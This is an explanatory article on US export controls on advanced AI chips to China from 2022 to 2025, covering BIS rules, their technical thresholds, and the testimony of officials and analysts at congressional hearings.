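# Witnesses at congressional hearings on AI chip export controls and smuggling, 2023–2025

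## The chip rules and the committees that examined them

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the restrictions. Between 2023 and 2025 three congressional committees held hearings on them: the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Senate Banking Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. They questioned the officials who ran BIS, former senior government officials and outside analysts. The disputes were mostly about which chips the rules should cover, how many were reaching China anyway, and what the controls cost American companies.

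The witnesses matter because much of the evidence is secret. BIS draws on classified reports and company data that the public never sees, so an official's testimony is sometimes the only public source for a number. Outside analysts have less information, but they don't have to defend an agency's position.

### How BIS controls an export

A company that wants to ship a controlled item applies to BIS for an export licence, and BIS reviews the application with the Departments of Defense, State and Energy. Thea Kendler, then the assistant secretary in charge of this work, described the process in her *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023). Reviewers consider the technology, the country, the end user, the other parties to the deal and the intended use. One of their main concerns is the risk of diversion, in which an item goes to a user, use or country that its export terms do not allow.

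The rules also set a starting point for each review. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant has to overcome an expected refusal, and under a "presumption of approval" the government needs a reason to refuse. Some applications are reviewed case by case, with neither presumption. In 2022 the agencies reviewed 5,064 applications for exports to China and denied or sent back about 26 per cent of them. The average review took about 90 days, compared with 43 for other countries. The 26 per cent figure omits many exports that the rules deter, because, as Kendler pointed out, companies seldom apply for a licence they expect BIS to refuse.

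The Entity List restricts exports to named foreign parties, which may receive specified US goods only under licence. By December 2023 it included more than 700 parties in China. BIS can grant these licences, though it often applies a presumption of denial. The restrictions cover only the parties named. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) gives the example of Honor, a business that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, sold to a Chinese government consortium in 2020. Huawei was on the list, but BIS never added Honor, which resumed licensing technology from US firms.

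The foreign direct product rule extends US controls to goods that foreign companies make with certain US technology, software or tools. In 2020 BIS used it to cover chips that any manufacturer in the world produced for Huawei with American equipment. Without such a rule, the controls on AI chips would have a very large gap, because foreign foundries, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make the most advanced ones.

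### The 2022 test, and two chips that passed under it

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released the first of the chip rules on 7 October 2022. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the agency argued that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, monitor its citizens and design weapons, including nuclear ones. It cited urgency as the reason for not waiting for public comment first.

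The rule required a licence for advanced chips going to China and for computers that contain them, with a presumption of denial. It created two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers, and widened the controls on 28 Chinese parties already on the Entity List. A separate part covered chipmaking equipment and Americans who help Chinese plants make advanced chips.

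A chip needed a licence only if it met two conditions together:

- its links to other chips (leaving out ordinary memory) could carry 600 gigabytes a second (GB/s) or more in total;
- its speed in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more.

The multiplication puts operations of different bit lengths on one scale. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second scores 4,800, and so does one that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations.

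Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, had two products that met or exceeded both limits. It rates the A100 at 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a score of 4,992 (312 × 16). The A100's link runs at 600 GB/s, exactly the limit. The newer H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of about 15,800.

But Nvidia could legally export a chip that avoided just one of the two conditions. It made versions for China, the A800 and H800, with links of 400 GB/s, and left their processing scores above 4,800. A slower link slows training, because developers split the work of training a large model across many chips, which sit idle while they wait for one another's results. The slowdown turned out to be tolerable. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service.

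### The 2023 update and the H20

BIS came to the same view of the modified chips. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which it released in October of that year, it wrote that certain uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". It dropped the link test and put two measures in its place:

Total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

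Performance density = total processing performance ÷ applicable die area

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of times a chip can multiply two numbers and add a third, in trillions per second. The industry counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, which is why the formula includes a 2. The A100's 312 trillion operations per second are thus 156 MacTOPS, and 2 × 156 × 16 again gives 4,992. The rule takes the highest result if a chip handles several bit lengths and adds the results together if it has several processing units. The applicable die area is the area, in square millimetres, of the chip's logic dies that use non-planar (three-dimensional) transistors, which are typical of production at about 16 nanometres and below.

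For chips that a company designs or markets for data centres, the thresholds were these:

| Total processing performance | Performance density | Export to China |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | any | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, presumption of denial |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days for its decision |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | Notify BIS and wait 25 days for its decision |

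The density test is meant to stop buyers from collecting many small chips in place of a few large ones. Three chips with a total processing performance of 1,600 each add up to 4,800, but none would need a licence under a simple 4,800 limit. With the density test, a 1,600 chip needs one if its die measures 270 square millimetres or less (1,600 ÷ 5.92). Analysts at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) explained that lowering the limit to 1,600 instead would have covered discontinued data-centre chips and consumer gaming chips, which the government did not want to control. Density is a rough proxy for how modern a chip is. The government also exempted gaming chips below 4,800 from these controls, and exporters only have to notify BIS about those above it.

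The first row of the table covered the A800 and H800 because they had kept their processing power, and their slower links no longer exempted them.

Nvidia responded in November 2023 with more chips for China, including the H20, an H100 with fewer working cores. Nvidia rates the H20 at 148 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its total processing performance is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 in the third row. Its die is the same size as the H100's, about 814 square millimetres, and the idle part counts towards the area. Its density is therefore 2,368 ÷ 814, or about 2.9, which is below the 3.2 in the fourth row. As a result, the chip needed neither a licence nor a notification.

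Nvidia gave up raw computing power in the H20. The new measures did not limit link speed or memory, and the company optimised the chip for memory bandwidth and for inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. In December 2024, BIS put controls on high-bandwidth memory, the type the H20 uses. In 2025, it required a licence for the H20 itself, then approved sales.

The 2022 controls had applied to China and Macau. The 2023 update added 43 countries, most of them in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, to block diversion through third countries. BIS also began to consider where a buyer has its headquarters. According to CSET, BIS would probably refuse a licence to ship H100s to a Saudi subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba, and probably approve one for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. A shipment to a German subsidiary of China's Tencent would also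 need a licence, which BIS would consider case by case. A Chinese company could still rent time on controlled chips in a data centre owned by an American cloud provider.

### The three tiers of the AI diffusion rule

By the end of 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had controls on what China could buy and some controls on the countries around it. The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 went much further and required a licence to export the most powerful chips to any country, with exceptions. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS reasoned that training the most advanced models takes large clusters of chips, so it could influence where such models are built by deciding where large clusters go. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models.

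The exceptions sorted countries into three groups, which most commentators called tiers.

The first tier was the United States and 18 partners: Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. Companies headquartered in the first tier could generally obtain chips there without a licence if they certified that they would meet certain conditions.

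The third tier was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. Nothing changed for them, and the presumption of denial stayed.

All other countries, including India, Brazil, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, were in the middle group. BIS rationed their chips by total processing performance (TPP). The table converts the rule's quantities into H100s, at about 15,800 TPP each.

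| Route for middle-tier countries | Limit in total processing performance | Roughly, in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders without a licence, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025–2027 in total | 790 million | 50,000 |
| "National validated end user", per company per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same, by 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

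A validated end user is a company that BIS has vetted in advance and that accepts security conditions. BIS set the company limits so that each would allow a cluster about twelve months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. BIS could double the allocation of a country whose government gave suitable assurances. Large cloud companies from the first tier could apply for a "universal" version of the status, which let them build data centres in most of the world, but they could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside the first tier and no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

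The AI diffusion rule gave exporters until 15 May 2025 to comply. The deadline never took effect because BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement officials not to apply it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reported in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

### The committees and their witnesses

House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking have the most influence over BIS of any congressional committees because they have jurisdiction over export controls in their respective chambers, though no committee can grant a licence or rewrite a BIS rule. They handle bills to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers. Senate Banking also examines the president's nominees for the top posts at BIS before the full Senate votes. Congress can also give BIS new powers through the annual defence bill,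 and it used the one for 2023 to expand the agency's authority over Americans who assist foreign military intelligence.

The House set up the Select Committee in January 2023 to investigate competition with China and recommend policy. It can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and publish reports, but it cannot send a bill to the floor, so its members have to take their proposals to other committees.

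The House Foreign Affairs Committee held two linked hearings on the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in 2023. The witnesses at *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I* all came from outside the government, though three had previously had careers in it. Serving officials testified at *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part II*. In 2025, the head of BIS under the second Trump administration was the only witness at the committee's hearing *Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget*.

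| Date | Committee | Title | Witnesses and their posts at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | House Foreign Affairs | Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I | Nazak Nikakhtar, chair of the national security practice at the law firm Wiley Rein, former assistant secretary of commerce; Steve Coonen, former adviser at the Defense Technology Security Administration; Giovanna Cinelli, fellow at the National Security Institute; Kevin Wolf, partner at the law firm Akin Gump and senior fellow at CSET, former assistant secretary of commerce for export administration |
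| 12 December 2023 | House Foreign Affairs, oversight subcommittee | Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part II | Matthew Axelrod, assistant secretary of commerce for export enforcement; Thea Kendler, assistant secretary of commerce for export administration |
| 12 June 2025 | House Foreign Affairs, Subcommittee on South and Central Asia | Bureau of Industry and Security FY26 Budget: Export Controls and the AI Arms Race | Jeffrey Kessler, under secretary of commerce for industry and security |

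A witness normally sends the committee a prepared statement before the hearing. The full text goes into the record, though the witness may read only a few minutes of it aloud. A serving official's statement gives the administration's position, and colleagues in other departments have usually had a chance to edit it.

Witnesses have less control over their answers to questions than over their prepared statements. The member picks the subject, typically has five minutes, and can press a witness who dodges. Answers can therefore include figures or concessions that were not in the statement. They can also include mistakes, and witnesses sometimes correct or complete an answer in writing weeks later. Members also make claims in their opening speeches and questions. Those claims are not testimony, and a witness who doesn't dispute one has not confirmed it.

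## Testimony from 2023 to 2024: were the new controls strict enough?

### The argument over approved licences

The House Foreign Affairs Committee held its first hearing of the new Congress, *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression* (2023), on 28 February 2023, less than five months after BIS released the chip rule. The chairman, Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, commended the rule but thought BIS was approving far too many licences. He said in his opening statement that in one recent six-month period BIS had approved licences for two companies on the Entity List, worth $60 billion for Huawei and $40 billion for SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer.

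McCaul then told Alan Estevez, the under secretary who ran BIS under President Biden, that between January and March 2022 BIS had denied 8 per cent of licence applications and approved more than $23 billion worth for listed Chinese companies. He asked how that was consistent with Estevez's promise to do everything in BIS's power to keep sensitive technology from China's military.

Estevez replied that "the entity list is not a blanket embargo." Each listing can have its own licensing policy. BIS was still applying a Huawei policy from the first Trump administration, which allowed sales of items below the level of 5G and cloud computing. SMIC had since come under the October 2022 rule on chipmaking equipment. Estevez added that other departments took part in the decisions and that the policies were under assessment.

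Gregory Meeks of New York, the committee's senior Democrat, had objected to this use of the figures before McCaul questioned Estevez. He said approvals will always far outnumber denials because companies rarely apply when they expect a refusal. He also valued licensing because it lets the government see what listed companies buy. He did not oppose releasing the data, but he had asked BIS for a document explaining it.

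Meeks was right about the 8 per cent denial rate, because a strict system with clear rules could produce a low rate as easily as a lax one. But his argument doesn't settle whether the $23 billion in approved sales was harmless. That depends on what the companies were selling, which outsiders could not check because the committee's disclosure left out item descriptions and applicants' names. The total may also overstate the actual trade, since a licence only permits a company to ship up to a certain amount.

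The 26 per cent that Thea Kendler later gave Congress is not comparable with McCaul's 8 per cent. McCaul counted denials in three months of data on listed companies. Kendler's figure covered all China applications in 2022 and included those that BIS returned without a decision, which it may do when an application is incomplete or needs no licence. Nine months of her data also predate the chip rule.

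### Why Wolf wanted a new arrangement among allies

McCaul also asked about talks with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make some of the most important chipmaking equipment. Estevez said such talks were confidential and offered a private briefing. On the same day, Kevin Wolf, who had held Kendler's job from 2010 to 2017, explained to senators why allies found it hard to copy American controls (Senate Banking Committee, *Advancing National Security and Foreign Policy Through Sanctions, Export Controls*, 2024).

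Governments coordinate export controls through four international groups called regimes. Wolf said that the present system dates from the 1990s and concentrates on items for making weapons. Many allies based their own export control laws on this system, so an allied government might share American worries about AI chips and still have no legal power to restrict their export. Kendler confirmed the problem a year later in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Protecting Emerging Technologies for Peace and Stability in the Indo-Pacific* (2024), saying that some partners' laws "may not conceive of" controls that originate outside the regimes.

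Wolf gave two further reasons. First, the old system assumes that officials can tell a civilian item from a military one, but China's policy of "military-civil fusion" deliberately merges commercial and military research. Second, each member of a regime has a veto. Russia belongs to three of the four regimes and, Wolf said, was apparently using its veto.

He proposed a new regime to handle the weapons-related controls that Russia could block and to cover technologies that matter for long-term competition with China and Russia. He admitted that this would be very hard. Allies suspected the United States of using controls to help its own companies, so he suggested lowering trade barriers among members as an incentive to join.

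Wolf (2023), in *Prepared Remarks of Kevin Wolf*, also asked Congress to fund a Commerce Department office to study whether export controls work and identify those that do more harm than good.

### The former officials disagree about BIS

Wolf testified again on 11 May 2023, this time to the oversight subcommittee of House Foreign Affairs. The subcommittee's chairman, Brian Mast, a Florida Republican, opened by saying that the rules were "wasted words if we don't actually enforce them", according to *Biden's China Bans*, an account of the hearing by the Coalition for Prosperous America, an advocacy group.

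Two witnesses thought the problem was how BIS makes decisions. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, described an agency with tough enforcement officials and "pro-business" licensing officials, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs More Resources, 'Culture Shift,' House Subcommittee Hears* (2023). She wanted "a complete culture shift on the licensing side". She thought that giving a listed company case-by-case review practically takes it off the Entity List.

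Steve Coonen, who had reviewed export policy at the Pentagon, said that BIS approves applications unless it has specific indications or intelligence of diversion. He said such evidence is "extremely difficult to obtain". He wanted a presumption of denial for many more items.

Coonen's argument concerned the burden of proof, and BIS's description of its own practice partly supports him. Kendler told the Senate that month that the agencies deny applications "where there is evidence of a substantial risk of diversion". If evidence is scarce, even careful reviewers will approve some sales that end up helping the Chinese military. A presumption of denial would stop more of these sales but would also block harmless ones. Where a foreign company makes the same product, the Chinese buyer can get it there instead. Kendler later repeated a former BIS chief's comparison, saying that controls imposed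 by one country alone are "like damming half the river".

Wolf thought BIS needed at least twice its budget, with more data analysts and far more enforcement staff. Jason Crow of Colorado, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, agreed that staffing had not kept up with the work Congress had given the agency. Giovanna Cinelli, a trade lawyer and former Navy intelligence officer, wanted money for classifying products properly. She also wanted simpler rules, because exporters could need a technical expert, an economist and a lawyer to follow the existing ones.

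Wolf said that many decisions rested on "gut and anecdote and partial data". BIS had no major system for measuring the effects of its rules, so Nikakhtar and Coonen could not show how much harm the approvals had done. BIS would also struggle to show how much the restrictions had helped.

### What Kendler said the rule had achieved

Kendler told the Senate Banking Committee on 31 May 2023 that the controls were "already having an impact" in China. She appeared with Matthew Axelrod, the head of enforcement at BIS. Part of her evidence was that licence applications involving China had fallen by 26.2 per cent between 2021 and 2022, while their average review time had increased by about two weeks.

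The rest was about China's chip industry. Manufacturers label each generation of chips in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer generations, and the controls on Chinese logic-chip plants start at 14. Kendler offered three signs that they were working:

- China was pouring money into its chip sector, though money alone could not solve its problem.
- Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's only maker of lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on chips, had made no major advance beyond its 90-nanometre equipment.
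- SMIC had removed 14-nanometre production from the services on its website.

She went further on 20 July before the House Select Committee on the CCP. The committee's page, *The Biden Administration's PRC Strategy* (2023), lists her as a witness with Ely Ratner of the Defense Department and Daniel Kritenbrink of the State Department. According to *House Select Committee on the CCP* (2023), a summary by the financial industry association SIFMA, she called the October 2022 rule "extremely effective" in limiting China's ability to use AI and supercomputing for its military. TechTarget's *U.S. walks line between diplomacy, security with China* reports the same claim in milder terms. Neither account includes any evidence for it.

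The claim was oddly timed, because Nvidia could still legally sell China the A800 and H800, which it had designed to pass the 2022 test. Helen Toner, an analyst at CSET, later told a House Judiciary subcommittee that DeepSeek had imported the chips for its model in 2023, while these sales were still legal. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025) quotes her as saying that the controls were imperfect but showed signs of "being a huge success".

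The Select Committee's leaders, Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, an Illinois Democrat, were less satisfied. On 28 July they wrote to the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, that Chinese companies had found ways around the rule, according to a committee press release (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). BIS extended the controls to both chips that October.

### Huawei, and lists against sectors

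At the 20 July hearing, Gallagher pressed hardest on Huawei. He wanted BIS to request a vote on denying the company all US technology, and he believed the administration had held back new controls to ease relations with Beijing. Ratner said officials were still waiting for information on what a wider ban would cost.

Kendler answered that "absolutely no advanced technology is permitted" to go to Huawei. That is compatible with what Estevez had said in February if "advanced" means 5G and above. Kendler also argued, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Call for More China, Huawei Controls* (2023), that the chip rule applied to a type of technology across all of China, and suggested that this might work better than a listing for one company.

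Some Republicans wanted much more than a ban on Huawei. Blaine Luetkemeyer of Missouri said the United States had "to stop everything going to China". Kendler replied that plenty of trade did no harm to national security, and that some American companies paid for research with their profits from China.

Six days later, the House Select Committee on the CCP held its hearing *Commanding Heights* (2023) with three witnesses from outside government: Josh Wolfe, a venture capitalist; William Evanina, a former head of US counterintelligence; and Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund, a policy institute. Gallagher opened by comparing American research to a bucket with holes in it. He said the country could plug the holes by enforcing export controls, "but we choose not to". He gave no example of a control that BIS had failed to enforce. In their opening statements, Wolfe asked for more research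 funding and a welcome for foreign scientists, and Evanina put American losses from stolen intellectual property at $300 billion to $600 billion a year. Gorman cited an Australian institute's ranking that placed China first in 37 of 44 technologies.

### The hearing of 12 December 2023

McCaul published his own review of BIS five days before Kendler and Axelrod next testified. Bloomberg Law's *Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* (2023) describes a 61-page report in which he accused the agency of approving sensitive exports too readily and being slow to punish violations. The trade newsletter WTTL reported in *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform* that the review drew extensively on Coonen's work, so it was not fully independent of the May testimony.

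The members then spent much of the hearing asking why BIS had recently taken a forensic institute of China's Ministry of Public Security off the Entity List. Mast responded to Kendler's answers with "Don't try to bullshit a bullshitter," according to WTTL's *House Panel Grills BIS Leaders*.

Eliot Kang, an assistant secretary of state, gave a fuller explanation in January 2024, when he told a House subcommittee that the removal had won better Chinese cooperation against fentanyl. Although the institute had nothing to do with AI chips, Kang's answer gave some support to Gallagher's suspicion that the administration would trade export restrictions for diplomatic gains.

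The written statements contained more about chips. Kendler described the October 2023 update as an adjustment to make the original policy effective. She repeated almost word for word what she had said in May about SMEE and SMIC.

By then the SMIC evidence was badly out of date. Huawei had started selling a new phone, the Mate 60 Pro, at the end of August. TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes electronics apart, found that SMIC had made the phone's processor with a 7-nanometre process, well past the 14-nanometre threshold. Kendler's statement did not mention the chip. SMIC may well have removed 14-nanometre production from its website, but that was a poor guide to what its factories could do. SMEE's lack of progress did not stop SMIC from making the chip, because SMIC was using lithography machines from ASML, a Dutch company.

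The administration's better argument concerned how many advanced chips China could make. Raimondo had told the House science committee in September that she had no evidence China could make 7-nanometre chips "at scale". Without the newest lithography machines, a manufacturer has to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. Export controls could therefore restrict output and raise costs even though they had failed to keep SMIC at 14 nanometres.

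### Axelrod's enforcement record

Axelrod (2023) reported in *Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod* a record of more than 130 end-use checks in China during the 2023 financial year. These visits need the Chinese government's cooperation, and it had previously allowed none for more than two years. In October 2022 Axelrod set deadlines that cleared the backlog of checks. If a government fails to arrange a check within 60 days, BIS may put the company on its Unverified List, a warning list for parties it has been unable to check. After 60 more days, BIS may move the company to the Entity List.

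BIS still made only about one check for every 39 China applications the agencies had reviewed in 2022. A check also shows only where an item is on the day of the visit, and inspectors cannot visit a buyer they don't know about.

His largest case was against Seagate, an American maker of hard disk drives. After the foreign direct product rule for Huawei took effect in 2020, Seagate's two competitors stopped selling drives to Huawei. Seagate kept selling, became Huawei's only supplier and shipped it millions of drives. In April 2023 BIS announced a $300 million penalty, the largest it had ever imposed on its own. Seagate admitted the conduct, and it could lose its export privileges for five years if it broke key terms of the settlement. The case showed that BIS would punish a large American company, but Seagate had sold to Huawei openly, unlike smugglers, who hide their customers.

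Axelrod listed these enforcement actions for 2023:

| Month | Goods or action | Destination or target |
|---|---|---|
| January | Aeronautics software | Beihang University, China |
| March | Aviation-related items | Russia |
| March | Electrical cables and connectors | Iran |
| April | Hard disk drives | Huawei |
| May | Seizure of 13 web domains | Hezbollah |
| May | First cases of a new technology strike force, including aircraft parts for Russia | China, Russia and Iran |
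| August | Firearms | Dominican Republic |
| September | Micro-displays for uses such as rifle scopes | Russia |
| October | Dual-use electronics, including integrated circuits | Russia |
| November | Evasion of controls for companies tied to the Russian military | Russia |

None of the cases he described involved AI chips. The closest items to AI chips were the integrated circuits, some of which matched parts from Russian weapons in Ukraine. He gave few details of the strike force's first cases, which five US attorneys' offices had brought. At least one later inquiry also focused on Russia. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024) examined how BIS enforced its semiconductor controls.

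People may have been smuggling AI chips even though none were on the list. Export investigations can take years, and for most of 2023 Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle because they could legally buy the H800. Prosecutors brought cases over smuggled Nvidia chips in 2025. But Axelrod's testimony at the end of 2023 gave Congress no way to judge how well BIS was enforcing the chip rule in particular.

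### "No big gaps", and SMIC again

On 17 January 2024 Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican, asked Kendler where the biggest gaps were in protecting critical technologies in the Indo-Pacific. "There are no big gaps," Kendler said, referring to a White House list of 19 technology categories. She explained that controls generally set a minimum level of performance, so newer and better products fall under them automatically.

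Kang, who testified alongside her, saw "a glaring gap" in the related area of investment. American investors can pass on expertise to a Chinese company along with their money, while export controls, he said, deal mostly with physical goods. Kendler confirmed that BIS does not control the flow of money. In July, the Senate Banking Committee (2024) held a hearing on how to coordinate export controls with investment security.

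There were gaps in the chip rules as well: when Kendler spoke, Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence.

At the same hearing, Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, explained that listing companies by name is a weak control because a Chinese buyer can set up a new company "as sinless as a newborn babe", and the United States would have no grounds for acting against it.

Estevez took a similar view when he returned to the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 21 March 2024. He preferred controls on whole sectors to lists of companies. With sector-wide controls, regulators don't have to chase each new front company, but the controls require a technical threshold, and Nvidia had twice designed chips to fall just outside one.

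Members also asked whether SMIC had broken US law by making the 7-nanometre chip for Huawei. "Potentially," Estevez said. SMIC's factories used a lot of American equipment, which brought their work for Huawei under the 2020 foreign direct product rule. Estevez did not conclude that SMIC had made the chip without permission.

Seven months later, TechInsights found a processor made by TSMC inside one of Huawei's Ascend AI chips. TSMC, which had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020, suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a matching part. Sophgo denied any dealings with Huawei. Kendler's assurance that "absolutely no advanced technology" was permitted to reach Huawei was correct about the rule, but Huawei had obtained the processors anyway. Raimondo's doubts about scale were better supported by a June 2025 estimate from Estevez's successor, Jeffrey Kessler, that Huawei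 could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

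## The head of BIS before Congress in 2025: the diffusion rule, Huawei and sales to China

Jeffrey Kessler took over BIS from Alan Estevez in March 2025. He was a trade lawyer who had enforced trade laws at the Commerce Department during the first Trump administration. The Senate Banking Committee held his nomination hearing on 27 February. The day before, Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts, the committee's senior Democrat, wrote to him that, given DeepSeek's progress, the new administration should strengthen the AI chip rules President Biden had issued in January, according to Reuters' *Democratic senator urges Trump Commerce nominee to take hard line on China* (2025).

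Kessler (2025), in *Prepared Statement of Jeffrey I. Kessler*, put AI first in a list of fields where China was catching up. He wanted strong enforcement but also wanted to spare American companies "overly complex rules". He did not name the AI diffusion rule, though the phrase matches a complaint many companies were making about it.

A senator asked Kessler about the TSMC processors found in Huawei's AI chips. He called the report "a huge concern" and said BIS should use all its powers to investigate and punish, Karen Freifeld reported for Reuters. The Senate confirmed him on 13 March by 54 to 45, according to Congress.wiki's *Under Secretary of Commerce for Industry and Security*.

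### The end of the diffusion rule

Companies had until 15 May to comply with the diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. On 30 April, a group of House members urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to withdraw the rule or change its basic structure, in a letter published by Rep. McCormick's office (2025). Industry executives, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Lisa Su of the chip designer AMD, testified about AI competition before the Senate Commerce Committee on 8 May. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz of Texas, said at the hearing that President Trump had confirmed he would rescind the rule, according to TechTarget's *Trump targets AI diffusion rule as big tech talks AI race*.

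The announcement came five days later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives as its main reasons that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". Kessler called the policy "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and told his enforcement staff not to apply it.

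The diplomatic complaint had some merit, since the middle tier included Poland, Israel and India. Republicans also argued that the rule would backfire. In July, Mark Alford (2025), a Missouri Republican, and colleagues wrote to Lutnick that it "would have helped China win the AI race". The usual reasoning is that countries that can't get enough American chips will buy Chinese ones. But Kessler himself told the House in June that Huawei would deliver most or all of its AI chips inside China, so in 2025 the company had few for other countries. The argument is stronger for later years, because governments choose suppliers for data centres well before they fill them.

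Some of the rule's provisions also had support from both parties. On 31 July, Warren and Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, asked the administration to bring them back (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). They worried about American companies moving AI infrastructure abroad in return for what they called "generous subsidies and preferential treatment". Export Compliance Daily's *Senators Call for Keeping Certain Parts of AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) reports that they wanted to keep the security conditions for overseas data centres. The Congressional Research Service noted that dropping the rule also meant losing its proposed controls on Chinese use of computing centres in third countries.

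Some opponents of the rule still took a hard line on China. In a letter that appears in the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar AI chipmaker end user restrictions undermined by loopholes*, John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the committee, approved of the decision not to enforce the rule, which he thought endangered AI exports to allies. He also asked BIS to make chipmakers check their customers more carefully.

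Kessler promised a replacement for the diffusion rule but described it only in outline, as a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries. The week he testified in June, a BIS official said the agency was still discussing what to write, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Still 'Discussing' Replacement for AI Diffusion, Seeing Lengthy Licensing Times* (2025). Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) reports that BIS sent a final rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later.

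The administration stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in 2025 but did not rescind it, although people commonly say it did. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found on 12 May 2026 that the rule was still legally in effect. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) also concluded that the promise not to enforce it was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. BIS had still not repealed the diffusion rule by mid-2026 but planned to do so by the end of September, according to the law firm Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). Until it does, a new head of BIS could revive the rule by telling staff to enforce it.

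### Chips for the Gulf

The older rules stayed in force, including the 2023 licence requirement for most of the Middle East. Kessler appeared before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 12 June 2025, just after the administration had made large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Sydney Kamlager-Dove of California, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, asked whether either government had signed an agreement to stop Chinese companies from obtaining the chips or using them remotely. Kessler based his answer on the 2023 licence requirement.

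Kessler replied that the governments were "very much aware of the security requirements", according to Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most*. He said BIS would have to approve the exports and would consider whether the chips would be secure abroad. He was describing a future review, and did not say that either government had signed anything. Remote use is also hard to judge in advance, because the chip never leaves the approved building.

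Kessler saw the administration's strategy as having two halves. The Gulf deals would get other countries to build on American chips and so "help cement America's primacy", while export controls would keep American technology out of the products of companies like Huawei. He said allies had moved closer to American controls, but acknowledged that adversaries were using the remaining gaps to advance.

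### Two readings of 200,000 chips

Lutnick had recently said that China could make about 200,000 AI chips. At the June hearing Bill Huizenga, the Michigan Republican who chaired the subcommittee, asked whether that was the government's formal estimate and whether it covered Huawei alone or all of China. Kessler answered that Huawei's capacity to produce Ascend chips in 2025 would be "at or below 200,000".

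Ami Bera, a California Democrat, called this "a surprisingly small number". Zafar compares it with an estimate by the research firm Omdia that Nvidia shipped at least two million AI chips to its largest customers in 2024. Huawei could not meet the demand for its chips. If a company with Huawei's money and engineers can make only a tenth as many chips as Nvidia sells to its largest customers, the controls on chipmaking equipment are probably greatly limiting its production.

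But Kessler himself said, "It's critical for us not to have a false sense of security," because China was spending huge sums to make more and better chips and was "catching up quickly". Reuters' *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year* (2025) also reports that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had said two days earlier that China was three to six months behind. The White House then explained that he meant AI models and that Chinese chips were one to two years behind.

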